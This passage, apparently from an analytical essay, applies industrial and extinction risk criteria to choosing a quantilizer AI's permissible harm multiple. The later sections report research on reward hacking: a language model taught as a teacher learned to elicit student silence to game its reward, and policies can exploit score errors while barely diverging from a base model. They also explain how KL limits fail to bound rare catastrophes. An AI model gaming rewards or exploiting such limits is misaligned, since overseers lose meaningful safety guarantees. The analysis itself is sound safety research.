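The human controllers would also fail in the last two rows, so the line is too strict for a whole country. British aviation would fail too, because HSE put the chance of an air crash in the UK killing 500 or more people at 1 in 1,000 a year, which is 50 times what the line allows. A national limit has to be looser than a limit for one factory, but how much looser is a separate decision.

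The transport committee let the limit grow with the amount of activity. It multiplied the risk per tonne of dangerous substances at Canvey by the tonnage handled nationally, and called the result a scrutiny level, above which the risk deserved special study. The committee could not decide whether this level, or any other, should count as intolerable for the nation. A limit that grows in proportion to the number of sites gives the same multiple as a limit on each site, so M would stay at 5 for identical plants. Expansion alone would never breach the limit, however many accidents it caused in total.

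A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences worked in the other direction, starting from a limit on the yearly deaths the whole country should accept from an activity and dividing it among the activity's sites. In the formula that TU Delft gives, each site's allowance is inversely proportional to the number of sites, so doubling that number halves both the allowance and the site's largest M. This protects the country as the number of sites grows, but operators who have changed nothing face a tighter limit whenever someone opens a new site.

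The Dutch formula assumes that sites are independent, so that an accident at one does not change the probability of an accident at another. This assumption could fail if one AI system runs all of them. In the earlier example, one of 1,000 equally likely policies is fatal. If human teams at two plants choose separately, the chance that both choose the fatal policy is 1 in a million. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes a separate draw at each plant, that chance is up to 1 in 10,000. If it makes one draw and copies the policy to both plants, the chance is up to 1 in 100, which is up to 10,000 times the human level. In both cases, the chance of the fatal policy at each plant alone is at most ten times the human level.

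The theorem still holds here, because it covers only the action the system draws. To keep the tenfold ceiling for disasters at both plants, the system would have to treat the pair of policies as a single action and choose from the pairs that two separate human teams would produce. The same method would work for 1,400 sites, but one tenfold allowance would have to cover them all, so the system could improve much less on human performance at each.

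A system that runs everywhere still needs a limit at each site, to protect each community from its own plant. The system as a whole also needs a limit, and simultaneous failures with the same cause should count as one accident under it. HSE's treatment of pipelines supports this, since a pipeline can count as one activity even when it passes through many communities. The same problem arises when each country sets its own limit. If 100 countries each tolerated one major accident every 100 years from the same system, the world could expect one a year on average.

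## Whether one large accident is worse than many small ones

The line C(N) = 0.01/N makes an accident that kills 1,000 people 1,000 times as serious as one that kills one person. Some regulators consider large accidents worse than that and draw a steeper line. At the chemical plant, changing the slope from −1 to −2 can lower the largest permissible harm multiple (M) from 5 to 0.25, so that even the human controllers fail the criterion.

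The attitude behind the steeper line is catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define it as preferring, among risks with the same expected number of deaths, the one whose death toll varies less. For example, the US president and vice-president do not fly together. If each plane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing, flying together would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing both. Flying separately cuts that to 1 in a million but creates an almost 2 in 1,000 chance of losing exactly one, and the expected number of deaths is 0.002 either way.

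A family might reasonably prefer to risk one large accident. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they each take a different plane, one will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, they have a 3 in 4 chance of all surviving and a 1 in 4 chance of all dying. Schelling thought they should fly together, a preference that Rheinberger and Treich call catastrophe acceptance.

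### From a slope of −1 to a slope of −2

A criterion line with slope −α has the form C(N) = K/Nᵅ. If each of a system's accidents kills N people and the system is exactly at the line, it causes K/Nᵅ⁻¹ expected deaths a year. With α = 1 this is K, whatever the size of the accidents. With α = 2 it is K/N, so a system whose accidents each kill 1,000 people is allowed only a thousandth as many expected deaths a year as one whose accidents each kill one.

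British practice generally uses a slope of −1, which TU Delft calls risk neutral. Dam safety authorities that consider risk explicitly mostly use frequency–number charts too, according to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*. The US Bureau of Reclamation's version plots the frequency of a dam failure against the deaths it would cause. The Bureau's guideline also has a slope of −1, so expected deaths are the same all along it.

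The Netherlands chose a slope of −2. Its line for each hazardous installation was:

C(N) = 0.001/N²

An accident with ten times as many deaths therefore had to be 100 times as rare. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, an article on Dutch flood policy, says the government developed this line for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas, then extended it to all major hazardous sites. The official reason for the slope was public aversion to large numbers of deaths. The line was a reference value, not a legal limit, so local authorities could approve a site above it if they justified doing so.

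An exponent of 2 also follows from limiting the standard deviation of the yearly death toll, as the Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed. Its criterion adds three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths. If an accident kills N people and has a low yearly frequency f, the standard deviation is about N√f, so limiting it means keeping f below a constant divided by N². For example, a 1 in 100 chance of one death and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 deaths both have an expected toll of 0.01, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second. The committee's measure therefore makes the second almost ten times as bad. The choice of three standard deviations is a judgement about how averse to be to large accidents, so the mathematics does not show that the aversion is justified.

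The Dutch line is 500 times stricter than the British one at 50 deaths and 10,000 times stricter at 1,000 deaths, where the plant's human controllers would exceed the Dutch limit 2,000-fold. But the two lines differ in height as well as slope. To isolate the effect of slope, we can draw a line with slope −2 through HSE's point of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, which gives C(N) = 0.5/N².

| Deaths (N) | Frequency under humans, F(N) | C(N)/F(N) with slope −1 | C(N)/F(N) with slope −2 |
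|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 500 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 50 |
| 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 5 | 0.25 |

The smallest ratio sets the limit, so M falls from 5 to 0.25. The humans would have to cause the largest accident a quarter as often before anyone could consider even a system that imitated them. For slopes in between, M is 2.7 at −1.2 and 1.1 at −1.5. The humans fail at any slope steeper than about −1.54.

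Abandoning criterion lines, as Evans and Verlander recommend, would not change this. If an accident with n deaths has a disutility of n², the plant's expected disutility is 2.03 a year, almost all of it from the largest accident. A system that had only accidents with 50 deaths, at the highest frequency HSE tolerates, would have an expected disutility of 0.5 a year. Using that as the limit gives M = 0.25 again.

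The steeper line is also looser for accidents with fewer than 50 deaths. It would allow a fatal accident every two years, while the line with slope −1 would allow one every 100 years. If the two lines crossed at 1,000 deaths instead of 50, both would allow M = 5. A regulator who chooses a slope therefore also has to defend the point the line passes through.

The exponent matters much less for deciding which sites to improve first. The Dutch flood article ranked the country's protected areas using slopes of −2 and −1, and the same eight areas were the most dangerous under both, in a slightly different order. The exponent matters more if one AI system runs many plants and could fail at all of them together. Suppose 1,400 plants each have the same small chance of an accident. The expected number of deaths is the same whether the accidents happen separately or all at once, so the two cases are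 equally bad under a neutral criterion. If disutility grows with the square of the deaths, the simultaneous case is 1,400 times as bad.

### What people choose when the expected deaths are equal

The idea that the public is especially averse to large accidents goes back at least to the 1970s. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that people seemed to accept much more harm from many small accidents than from rarer, more severe ones. Researchers have since tested this by asking people to choose between risks on behalf of others. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies published between 1981 and 2012. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, three show aversion, and three are mixed.

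Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Twenty per cent said the single accident was worse, and 67 per cent said the separate ones were. When asked how to spend a safety budget, 23 per cent preferred to prevent large accidents. In another study, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether to reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70 per cent chose to reduce the small ones, although reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10 per cent.

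Some studies estimate an exponent directly. Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, gave lay people and hazard experts choices involving between 1 and 100 deaths, and found neither group averse to large accidents. In choices about road safety, the estimated exponent was 0.84. At that exponent, an accident that kills 100 people is about 48 times as bad as one that kills a single person, so each death counts for roughly half as much. A line with that exponent through HSE's point would allow M = 5.3 at the plant, barely more than the neutral line allows, because accidents with one death would set the limit.

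Results like these depend heavily on wording. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that threatened 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a 1 in 3 chance of saving everyone and a 2 in 3 chance of saving nobody. When the question described the outcomes as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. When it described the same outcomes as deaths, only 22 per cent did. Druckman later mentioned both the lives saved and the deaths, and 43 per cent chose the certain programme.

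Other experiments probably measured views about fairness more than attitudes to large accidents. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to share a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Giving everyone the same dose left each islander with a 10 per cent chance of dying. Giving it all to one half left chances of 5 per cent in that half and 15 per cent in the other. Both options led to ten expected deaths, and all but one participant chose equal doses. This counts as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses spread out the possible death tolls slightly more. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths instead of 2.96, a difference too small to notice, and participants' choices almost perfectly matched their views about which option was fairer.

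The three results on the other side have weaknesses too. In one, 100 of 118 people would sacrifice one person to save 99 others rather than expose all 100 to a 1 in 100 risk each, but when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 preferred the shared risk. Another study found strong aversion among 22 senior French officials, who were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind. The third, by Itaoka and colleagues, is more relevant to the plant because it asked about nuclear accidents that could kill thousands, but respondents focused on the number of deaths and paid little attention to the probability.

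Most of the other studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and several concerned familiar dangers such as roads. A chemical plant run by a new AI system is a less familiar danger, more like a nuclear plant. Some of Rheinberger's participants also said they would hold a planner responsible for repeated small accidents but saw rare large ones as chance. A company could much less easily blame chance if it had knowingly chosen a system that was allowed to make large accidents five times as frequent.

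People may also accept large accidents because they cannot feel the difference between 100 deaths and 1,000. If so, their answers are a poor guide to how much those deaths matter. The experiments are therefore not a good reason to adopt an exponent below 1, but they seriously weaken the official Dutch reason for an exponent of 2.

### Harm beyond the deaths

A better reason for the steeper slope is that a large accident can damage the society around it. The experiments hardly test this, because participants usually consider a choice in isolation. Dutch policy already included this concern alongside public aversion. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for local authorities, describes the risk of accidents with many deaths as a measure of social disruption.

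A large accident may destroy a community's ability to recover. An explosion that killed 1,000 people in a town of 2,000 could leave the survivors without enough doctors, firefighters or teachers, whereas 1,000 deaths spread across a country would not. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein extends this argument to a whole country, comparing a 1 in a million chance of losing 200 million Americans with the certain loss of 200. The expected deaths are equal, but losing about two-thirds of the population would do far more than a million times the social damage of losing 200 people.

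A large accident can also cost more than a company can pay. At $6 million a death, an accident that killed 1,000 people would cost $6 billion. A company worth $1 billion could pay only a sixth of that, so fear of liability would give it too little reason to prevent the accident. Rheinberger and Treich suggest compulsory insurance as a partial remedy, although a large enough disaster could overwhelm insurers and courts as well.

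The fear that follows a disaster can also cause deaths. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* estimates that, in the three months after the 2001 attacks, the number of Americans who died on the roads because they drove instead of flying was higher than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked flights.

These are good reasons to worry about large accidents, but they do not support a slope of −2 across the whole range. With a disutility of n², one accident that kills 1,000 people is as bad as 400 accidents that kill 50 each (20,000 deaths in total), or a million accidents that kill one person each. It is hard to believe that an accident at a single chemical plant would cause that much knock-on harm. Sunstein's argument is strong at 200 million deaths, but it has little bearing on the difference between 50 and 1,000.

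### The lives that a steep line can cost

Someone who dies in an accident with 999 others loses as much as someone who dies alone. If every life counts equally and accidents cause no further harm, a regulator should minimise expected deaths, and using any exponent other than 1 will sometimes lead to more deaths. Suppose the plant's owner can afford one of two precautions. The first prevents every accident that kills 1, 10 or 50 people, saving 0.0022 expected lives a year. The second halves the frequency of the accident that kills 1,000, saving 0.001. Squaring the deaths favours the second, because it reduces the plant's disutility by 1.0 and the first reduces it by only 0.03. Across 1,400 identical plants, choosing the second would lead to about 1.7 more expected deaths a year.

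Standard cost–benefit analysis gives each expected death the same value, whether it comes from one large accident or many small ones. *How safe is safe enough?*, a Dutch thesis on industrial and flood safety, points out that the Dutch government used this approach in its studies of flood defences while also setting a risk limit for industrial sites that was disproportionately strict on accidents with large death tolls.

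Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. Condemning one person to certain death and giving 100 people a 1 in 100 risk each both cause one death on average, but the second could kill several people, so a consistently catastrophe-averse regulator would choose the first. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, proved in 1980 that whenever people's risks are independent, making those risks more equal also makes large death tolls more likely. A limit on individual risk would prevent the worst cases, but the conflict remains below that limit.

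### Counting the knock-on harm directly

Regulators can account for social damage explicitly, without using an exponent. *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities*, another of Keeney's papers, models the direct personal impact of deaths separately from their indirect impact on society, then combines the two. Suppose an accident at the plant that killed 1,000 people would cause another 500 deaths by overwhelming hospitals. Expected deaths would rise from 0.0042 to 0.0052 a year and, with a limit of 0.01, M would fall from 2.4 to 1.9.

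Estimates like this will be rough, but people can check and dispute them. They also give the company a reason to reduce indirect harm. If it paid for extra hospital capacity, the estimate of indirect deaths would fall and M could rise. Under the steeper line, the company would get no credit for reducing indirect harm unless the number of immediate deaths also fell.

The number of deaths is often a poor guide to an accident's wider damage. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, argues against using any function of the death toll to estimate that damage, partly because people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. The accident at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths but greatly affected the nuclear industry. One death caused by an AI system that runs hundreds of plants might damage public trust more than ten deaths in an ordinary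 fire.

Dutch practice has moved away from the line, though for a different reason. The guide for local authorities reports that officials and citizens found frequency–number curves hard to relate to. Since 2024, planners have used attention areas, where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (2026), a draft decree, explains that authorities must still consider the risk of multiple deaths inside these areas. Attention areas may lead to better planning, but they give no value for M, because they stay the same when an accident already included in them becomes ten times as frequent.

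The quantilizer's guarantee assumes that an action does the same expected harm whether a human or a machine chose it. That is reasonable for the direct harm from an explosion, but the indirect harm could be greater if an AI system caused it, because people might react more strongly. If an accident led to 500 indirect deaths when a human caused it and 1,000 when a machine did, the system could cause up to 2M times the human level of indirect harm. Expected deaths at the human accident rate would then be 0.0062 a year, and the limit of 0.01 would allow M = 1.6.

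## Catastrophes whose probability cannot be measured

Adding an accident's indirect deaths to its toll works only if most people survive the accident itself. If an event killed everyone on Earth, nobody would be left to recover or learn how to prevent another. The records that regulators use to estimate frequencies also contain no examples of such an event.

### Extending the lines to 8 billion deaths

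The formula for a criterion line can be applied to any number of deaths. At 8 billion deaths, the British line, 0.01/N, allows a frequency of 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year, or once in 800 billion years, which is almost 60 times the age of the universe. The steeper line through the same point, 0.5/N², allows about 8 × 10⁻²¹ a year. The choice of slope therefore changes the permissible frequency by a factor of 160 million, whereas at the chemical plant it changed the largest permissible multiple by a factor of 20.

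The officials who set the British criterion meant it for industrial sites like Canvey Island, and would probably endorse neither figure. HSE also warns that adding up different kinds of harm may require weights that nobody has agreed on, and gives the fear of irreversibly affecting future generations as an example. A line based on deaths leaves those generations out. The extended line is therefore useful mainly for showing what consistency with industrial safety would require.

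### Limits that people have proposed or borrowed

Physicists faced this question in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that its collisions could create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn the matter around it, and eventually the whole Earth, into more of itself. Two teams replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions without destroying the Moon or the stars. Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to put the risk over the collider's ten-year life at no more than about 1 in 10,000 on cautious assumptions, and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues used the rate at which stars explode to derive a bound of 2 in 100 million.

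Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that nobody had seriously asked how low the risk needed to be. With 6 billion people then alive, even the bound from Dar and colleagues allowed 120 expected deaths. Kent thought it clear that the collider would never have received political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. One of the physicists called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But anyone who is neutral or averse towards large accidents has to treat a risk of killing everyone, at the level of the bound, as at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. Only someone who gives each death less weight in a larger accident can disagree. With the exponent of 0.84 that Rheinberger found for road safety, that risk would be about as bad as three separate deaths.

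Kent's loosest limit follows from the same multiplication. If causing one death for certain is not negligible, a 1 in 6 billion chance of killing 6 billion people isn't either, so a negligible risk must be well below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. A stricter limit comes from British policy on radioactive waste, which set a maximum chance of 1 in a million a year for an event that would typically kill about five people. A global catastrophe would kill about a billion times as many, so the limit becomes 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Kent then counts people not yet born. If 10 billion people at a time, each living for 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years, a catastrophe now would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is 10 million times the present population, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

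The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ depends on a debatable reading of the waste policy, which protected the people most exposed to a disposal site. Kent treats the policy as a limit on accidents that kill five people. Reading it as a limit on individual risk would make the figure about a billion times looser.

Much looser figures have come from people who wanted to go ahead with a project. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded 3 in a million. Kent could find no calculation behind the number, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, suspected that Compton had made it up. Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN, the European physics laboratory, discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural one.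 An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Allowing for a good chance that humanity would survive the impact, the limit is about 10⁻⁹ a year.

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour looks similar but has a more practical origin. According to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. System failures caused about 10 per cent of these, or one accident per 10 million hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each condition is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

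The limit thus reflects the past safety record of aircraft and has no bearing on extinction. An AI system that ran continuously at 10⁻⁹ an hour would have a yearly accident risk of about 9 in a million. If the accident killed everyone, the expected toll would be 70,000 deaths a year.

The table converts these figures into harm multiples for an imaginary position in which humans would have a 10⁻¹² chance of causing extinction each year. Compton's figure and Kent's loosest limit each apply to a single project, but the table treats them as yearly.

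| Basis for the limit | Yearly limit | Expected deaths a year | Largest M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation's hourly limit, all year round | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 70,000 | 9 million |
| Compton | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 24,000 | 3 million |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ | 8 | 1,000 |
| Kent, less than one expected death | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 | 160 |
| British line, slope −1 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 1.25 |
| Kent, from radioactive waste policy | 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 |
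| British point, slope −2 | 8 × 10⁻²¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Kent, with future lives | 10⁻²² | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The largest multiple is almost 10¹⁷ times the smallest, so a regulator could justify nearly any answer by choosing a convenient precedent.

### What an accident-free record can show

Even if everyone agreed on a limit, someone would have to show that a system met it. Suppose an accident happens on average r times a year at each site. The probability of seeing none in n site-years is about e⁻ʳⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when r × n reaches 3. An accident-free record of n site-years therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that r is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

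The plant's worst accident has a frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year under human control. To show that a quantilizer does no worse, a company would need about 1.5 million site-years without such an accident, or more than 1,000 years of operation at 1,400 identical sites. By the same calculation, showing that a risk meets the extended British line would take 2.4 trillion years of observing the Earth.

The collider teams used the much longer natural record, but they faced the same difficulty. The bounds from Busza and colleagues correspond to an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's whole history. Kent points out that at that rate the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Requiring 95 per cent confidence would make the bounds three times weaker.

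A record of survival is even weaker evidence when the accident would have killed the observers. People can only live on a planet that still exists, so they would see much the same history whether such disasters were rare or common. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the collider's safety case had overlooked this, after the collider had been running for five years. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it with a model of when planets formed, and still put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

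The human baseline is just as hard to measure, because nobody has watched human controllers for 1.5 million site-years either. Suppose the true frequency of the plant's worst accident under human control is somewhere between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year. With M = 5, the ceiling is then between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year. The British line allows 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths, so this accident alone would permit M = 50 at the lowest frequency but only M = 0.5 at the highest. The theorem still guarantees the ratio, but the ceiling is as uncertain as the human frequency.

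### When the safety argument is wrong

Analysts usually make up for missing data with an argument, such as a physical theory or a model of how equipment fails. Ord and colleagues point out that the resulting probability holds only if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹² but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the true risk would be 1 in a million. The possibility of a mistake adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ to the risk, which makes the total about 1,000 times the original estimate. Lowering that estimate to 10⁻¹⁵ would make no practical difference.

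A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake may be too low an estimate. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. In the physical sciences, the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The argument by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance that the argument fails.

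For 12 years, Kent's critique mistakenly gave the weakest bound from Busza and colleagues as 1 in 5,000, twice its true value. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about colliders, gives the same wrong figure. The error doesn't affect Kent's conclusions, but in an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent had warned that even a 1 in a million chance of error is far too high when the aim is to rule out a global catastrophe.

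A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate, but when the estimate is 10⁻¹², the true risk can be at most 10⁻¹² lower and could be far higher. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid dropping one, because not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world and the two risks cancel out. Their reply doesn't apply to a collider or a powerful AI system, because people have described specific ways in which these could cause a disaster.

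The weakest part of the calculation is the risk if the argument fails, which is usually a guess. Ord and colleagues illustrate this with CERN's Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed must be below 0.15 per cent. They think it is too bold to assume this without further argument. But most flaws in a safety case do not make the activity dangerous, so the true figure could be far lower. The calculation shows that a very small risk estimate is worth little by itself, but it can't provide a better one.

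A quantilizer's guarantee also holds only if engineers have built the system the theorem describes. With M = 5, the plant's worst accident should have a yearly probability of at most 1 in 100,000. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the software fails to enforce the cap, in which case the yearly probability would be 1 per cent. This adds another 1 in 100,000 and doubles the upper limit. Reducing M from 5 to 1 would lower the combined limit by only 40 per cent, and no choice of M could bring it below 1 in 100,000.

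At that point, independent safeguards help more than a smaller multiple. A 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would quickly decay. If they didn't, they would also be unable to lose their electric charge, which a black hole would have to do to be dangerous. Even stable, neutral black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The black holes would be dangerous only if all three arguments failed. Ord and colleagues also recommend having a rival team look for flaws and checking a model's predictions against smaller, more common accidents. At the plant, engineers could compare the predicted rate of leaks with the actual rate.

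*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a co-author of the 2008 study has nevertheless spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Three good arguments can justify much more confidence than one, but not enough to support a probability that low.

### Choosing without probabilities

A decision involves deep uncertainty when nobody can put reliable probabilities on its outcomes. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, reviews methods that American regulators could use in such cases. The simplest is maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. If regulators know only that the human baseline lies within some range, the worst case for a quantilizer is M times the top of that range. This is lowest at M = 1, so a regulator who applied maximin to harm alone would never allow a higher multiple. Farber considers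 maximin crude, particularly when precaution means giving up large benefits.

A more flexible method, called α-maxmin, takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases, with weight α on the worst. In Farber's example, one model predicts $1 billion of harm and another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. If the decision-maker is neutral about risk within each model, the weighted harm is $5.5 billion with α = 0.5 and $9.1 billion with α = 0.9. A project worth $6 billion would therefore be acceptable with α = 0.5 but not with α = 0.9.

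Farber likes this method because elected officials can understand α as a measure of pessimism and take responsibility for it. However, someone must first decide which worst case is plausible enough to include. At $6 million a death, a 1 in a million chance of killing 8 billion people counts as $48 billion of harm, and a 1 in a billion chance counts as $48 million. The result could therefore depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure, which was the original problem.

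People often dislike a bet just because its odds are unknown. In a classic experiment, most participants preferred betting on an urn they knew was half red balls and half blue to betting on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they had to bet on. These choices break the standard rules of rational choice, since the unknown urn can't be both less than half red and less than half blue. Farber thinks the same caution is more reasonable outside the laboratory. If two models of a situation disagree completely, we probably don't understand it, and the truth may differ from both.

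In robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, analysts test policies under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without having to choose between models. They find the conditions in which a policy fails and revise it. At the plant, analysts could look for a multiple that meets the British line under nearly every plausible baseline. If the worst accident might be ten times as frequent as estimated, no multiple of 1 or more would pass. They would then look for precautions that help whatever the baseline is.

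This is probably the most useful of these methods for choosing M, but it covers only the possibilities analysts think of. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can usually correct an AI system's score to rule out any failure they have identified, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

### How the form of the limit affects rare events

A quantilizer's cap applies to every action, so it covers failures that nobody has listed. AI developers more often limit or penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a system's behaviour differs from a base distribution on average. If the system takes action a with probability Q(a) and humans take it with probability D(a), the divergence is:

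KL = Σ Q(a) × ln(Q(a)/D(a))

Divergence is measured here in nats. A quantilizer with M = 2.7 makes each action it keeps 2.7 times as likely as it is under human behaviour, so its divergence from human behaviour is ln 2.7, or about 1 nat. No event can then have more than 2.7 times its human probability. But other policies within 1 nat of human behaviour can make some events far more than 2.7 times as likely, because the divergence limit applies only to an average.

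Suppose humans would cause a catastrophe with probability p = 10⁻⁹ and a policy raises this to a. The divergence is smallest if the policy leaves the relative probabilities of all actions that cause the catastrophe unchanged, and does the same for all other actions. It is then:

a × ln(a/p) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

With a = 0.059, the first term is 0.059 × ln(59,000,000), or about 1.06, and the second is about −0.06. The total is 1 nat, so the policy can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to about 6 per cent, which is 59 million times its human probability.

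| Probability under humans | Ceiling with M = 2.7 | Ceiling with a limit of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 in 1,000 | 22% |
| 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 9.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 2.7 in a billion | 5.9% |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.7 in a trillion | 4.3% |

The limit of 1 nat gives little more protection against a one-in-a-trillion event than against a one-in-a-million event. A KL limit would have to be about a billionth of a nat to hold a one-in-a-billion event to 2.7 times its probability under human behaviour, and a limit that small would leave the system almost no room to improve on people.

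*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a related result about scores that equal an action's true value plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are not very rare, some policies can get an arbitrarily high score by occasionally taking an action whose score is an enormous overestimate. These policies barely diverge from the base and gain no true value. The scoring models tested in the paper seemed to have light tails, so the result was more a warning about future systems than a description of those in use in 2024.

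Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that samples from the base distribution but takes only actions that score above a threshold, which is essentially a quantilizer. If the errors in the score are independent of true value and have much heavier tails than true value does, raising the threshold far enough returns the average true value to that of the base distribution. A company that chose a very high M could therefore get excellent scores but no real benefit, while raising the ceiling on harm.

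Goldilocks' Law, the encouraging result from Marklund and colleagues, also relies on a KL penalty. It concerns average performance, which can improve even as the chance of a catastrophe rises, so unlike a cap on ratios, it does not limit rare disasters.

### Imitating people in situations that have never occurred

Both kinds of limit require a base distribution, which in practice a model must learn from examples of human behaviour. Examples can't establish probabilities as low as one in a billion. By the rule of three, a million recorded decisions without a particular action show only that people take it in fewer than about 3 in a million decisions.

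Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this uncertainty can defeat a KL limit. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't rule out behaviour that the people it imitates would never choose. It should be especially slow to rule out behaviour that is simple to describe, such as maximising the score. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealised imitator, once something unprecedented happens, some policy scores almost as well as possible while diverging only modestly from the imitator. The bound on this divergence depends on how short a program can describe the score, the event and one other quantity, and it holds however safe the people were. More training data makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but only extremely slowly.

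Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited its divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. The system often learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Switching to silence used much of the permitted divergence early on, and staying silent then added very little. A limit of 10 nats is enough for the system to always choose behaviour that has a 1 in 22,000 chance under the original model. The researchers doubt that real teachers would ignore a student even that often. The experiment shows a system exploiting behaviour that was unlikely under the original model, but it does not confirm the theorem, which concerns an imitator that nobody could build.

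A quantilizer with a learned base distribution has a milder version of the problem. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in a million to an action that humans would take with a probability of 1 in a billion. With M = 2.7, the quantilizer's probability of taking it could be as high as 2.7 in a million, or 2,700 times the human level. For a policy within 1 nat of the same model, the probability could be 9.5 per cent.

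Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It uses a set of plausible models of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely a human is to take an action. A quantilizer that gives no action more than M times the imitator's probability therefore gives none more than M times the real human probability. When the models differ, the lowest probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. It would also ask for help most often in unfamiliar situations, where people may be least able to provide it.

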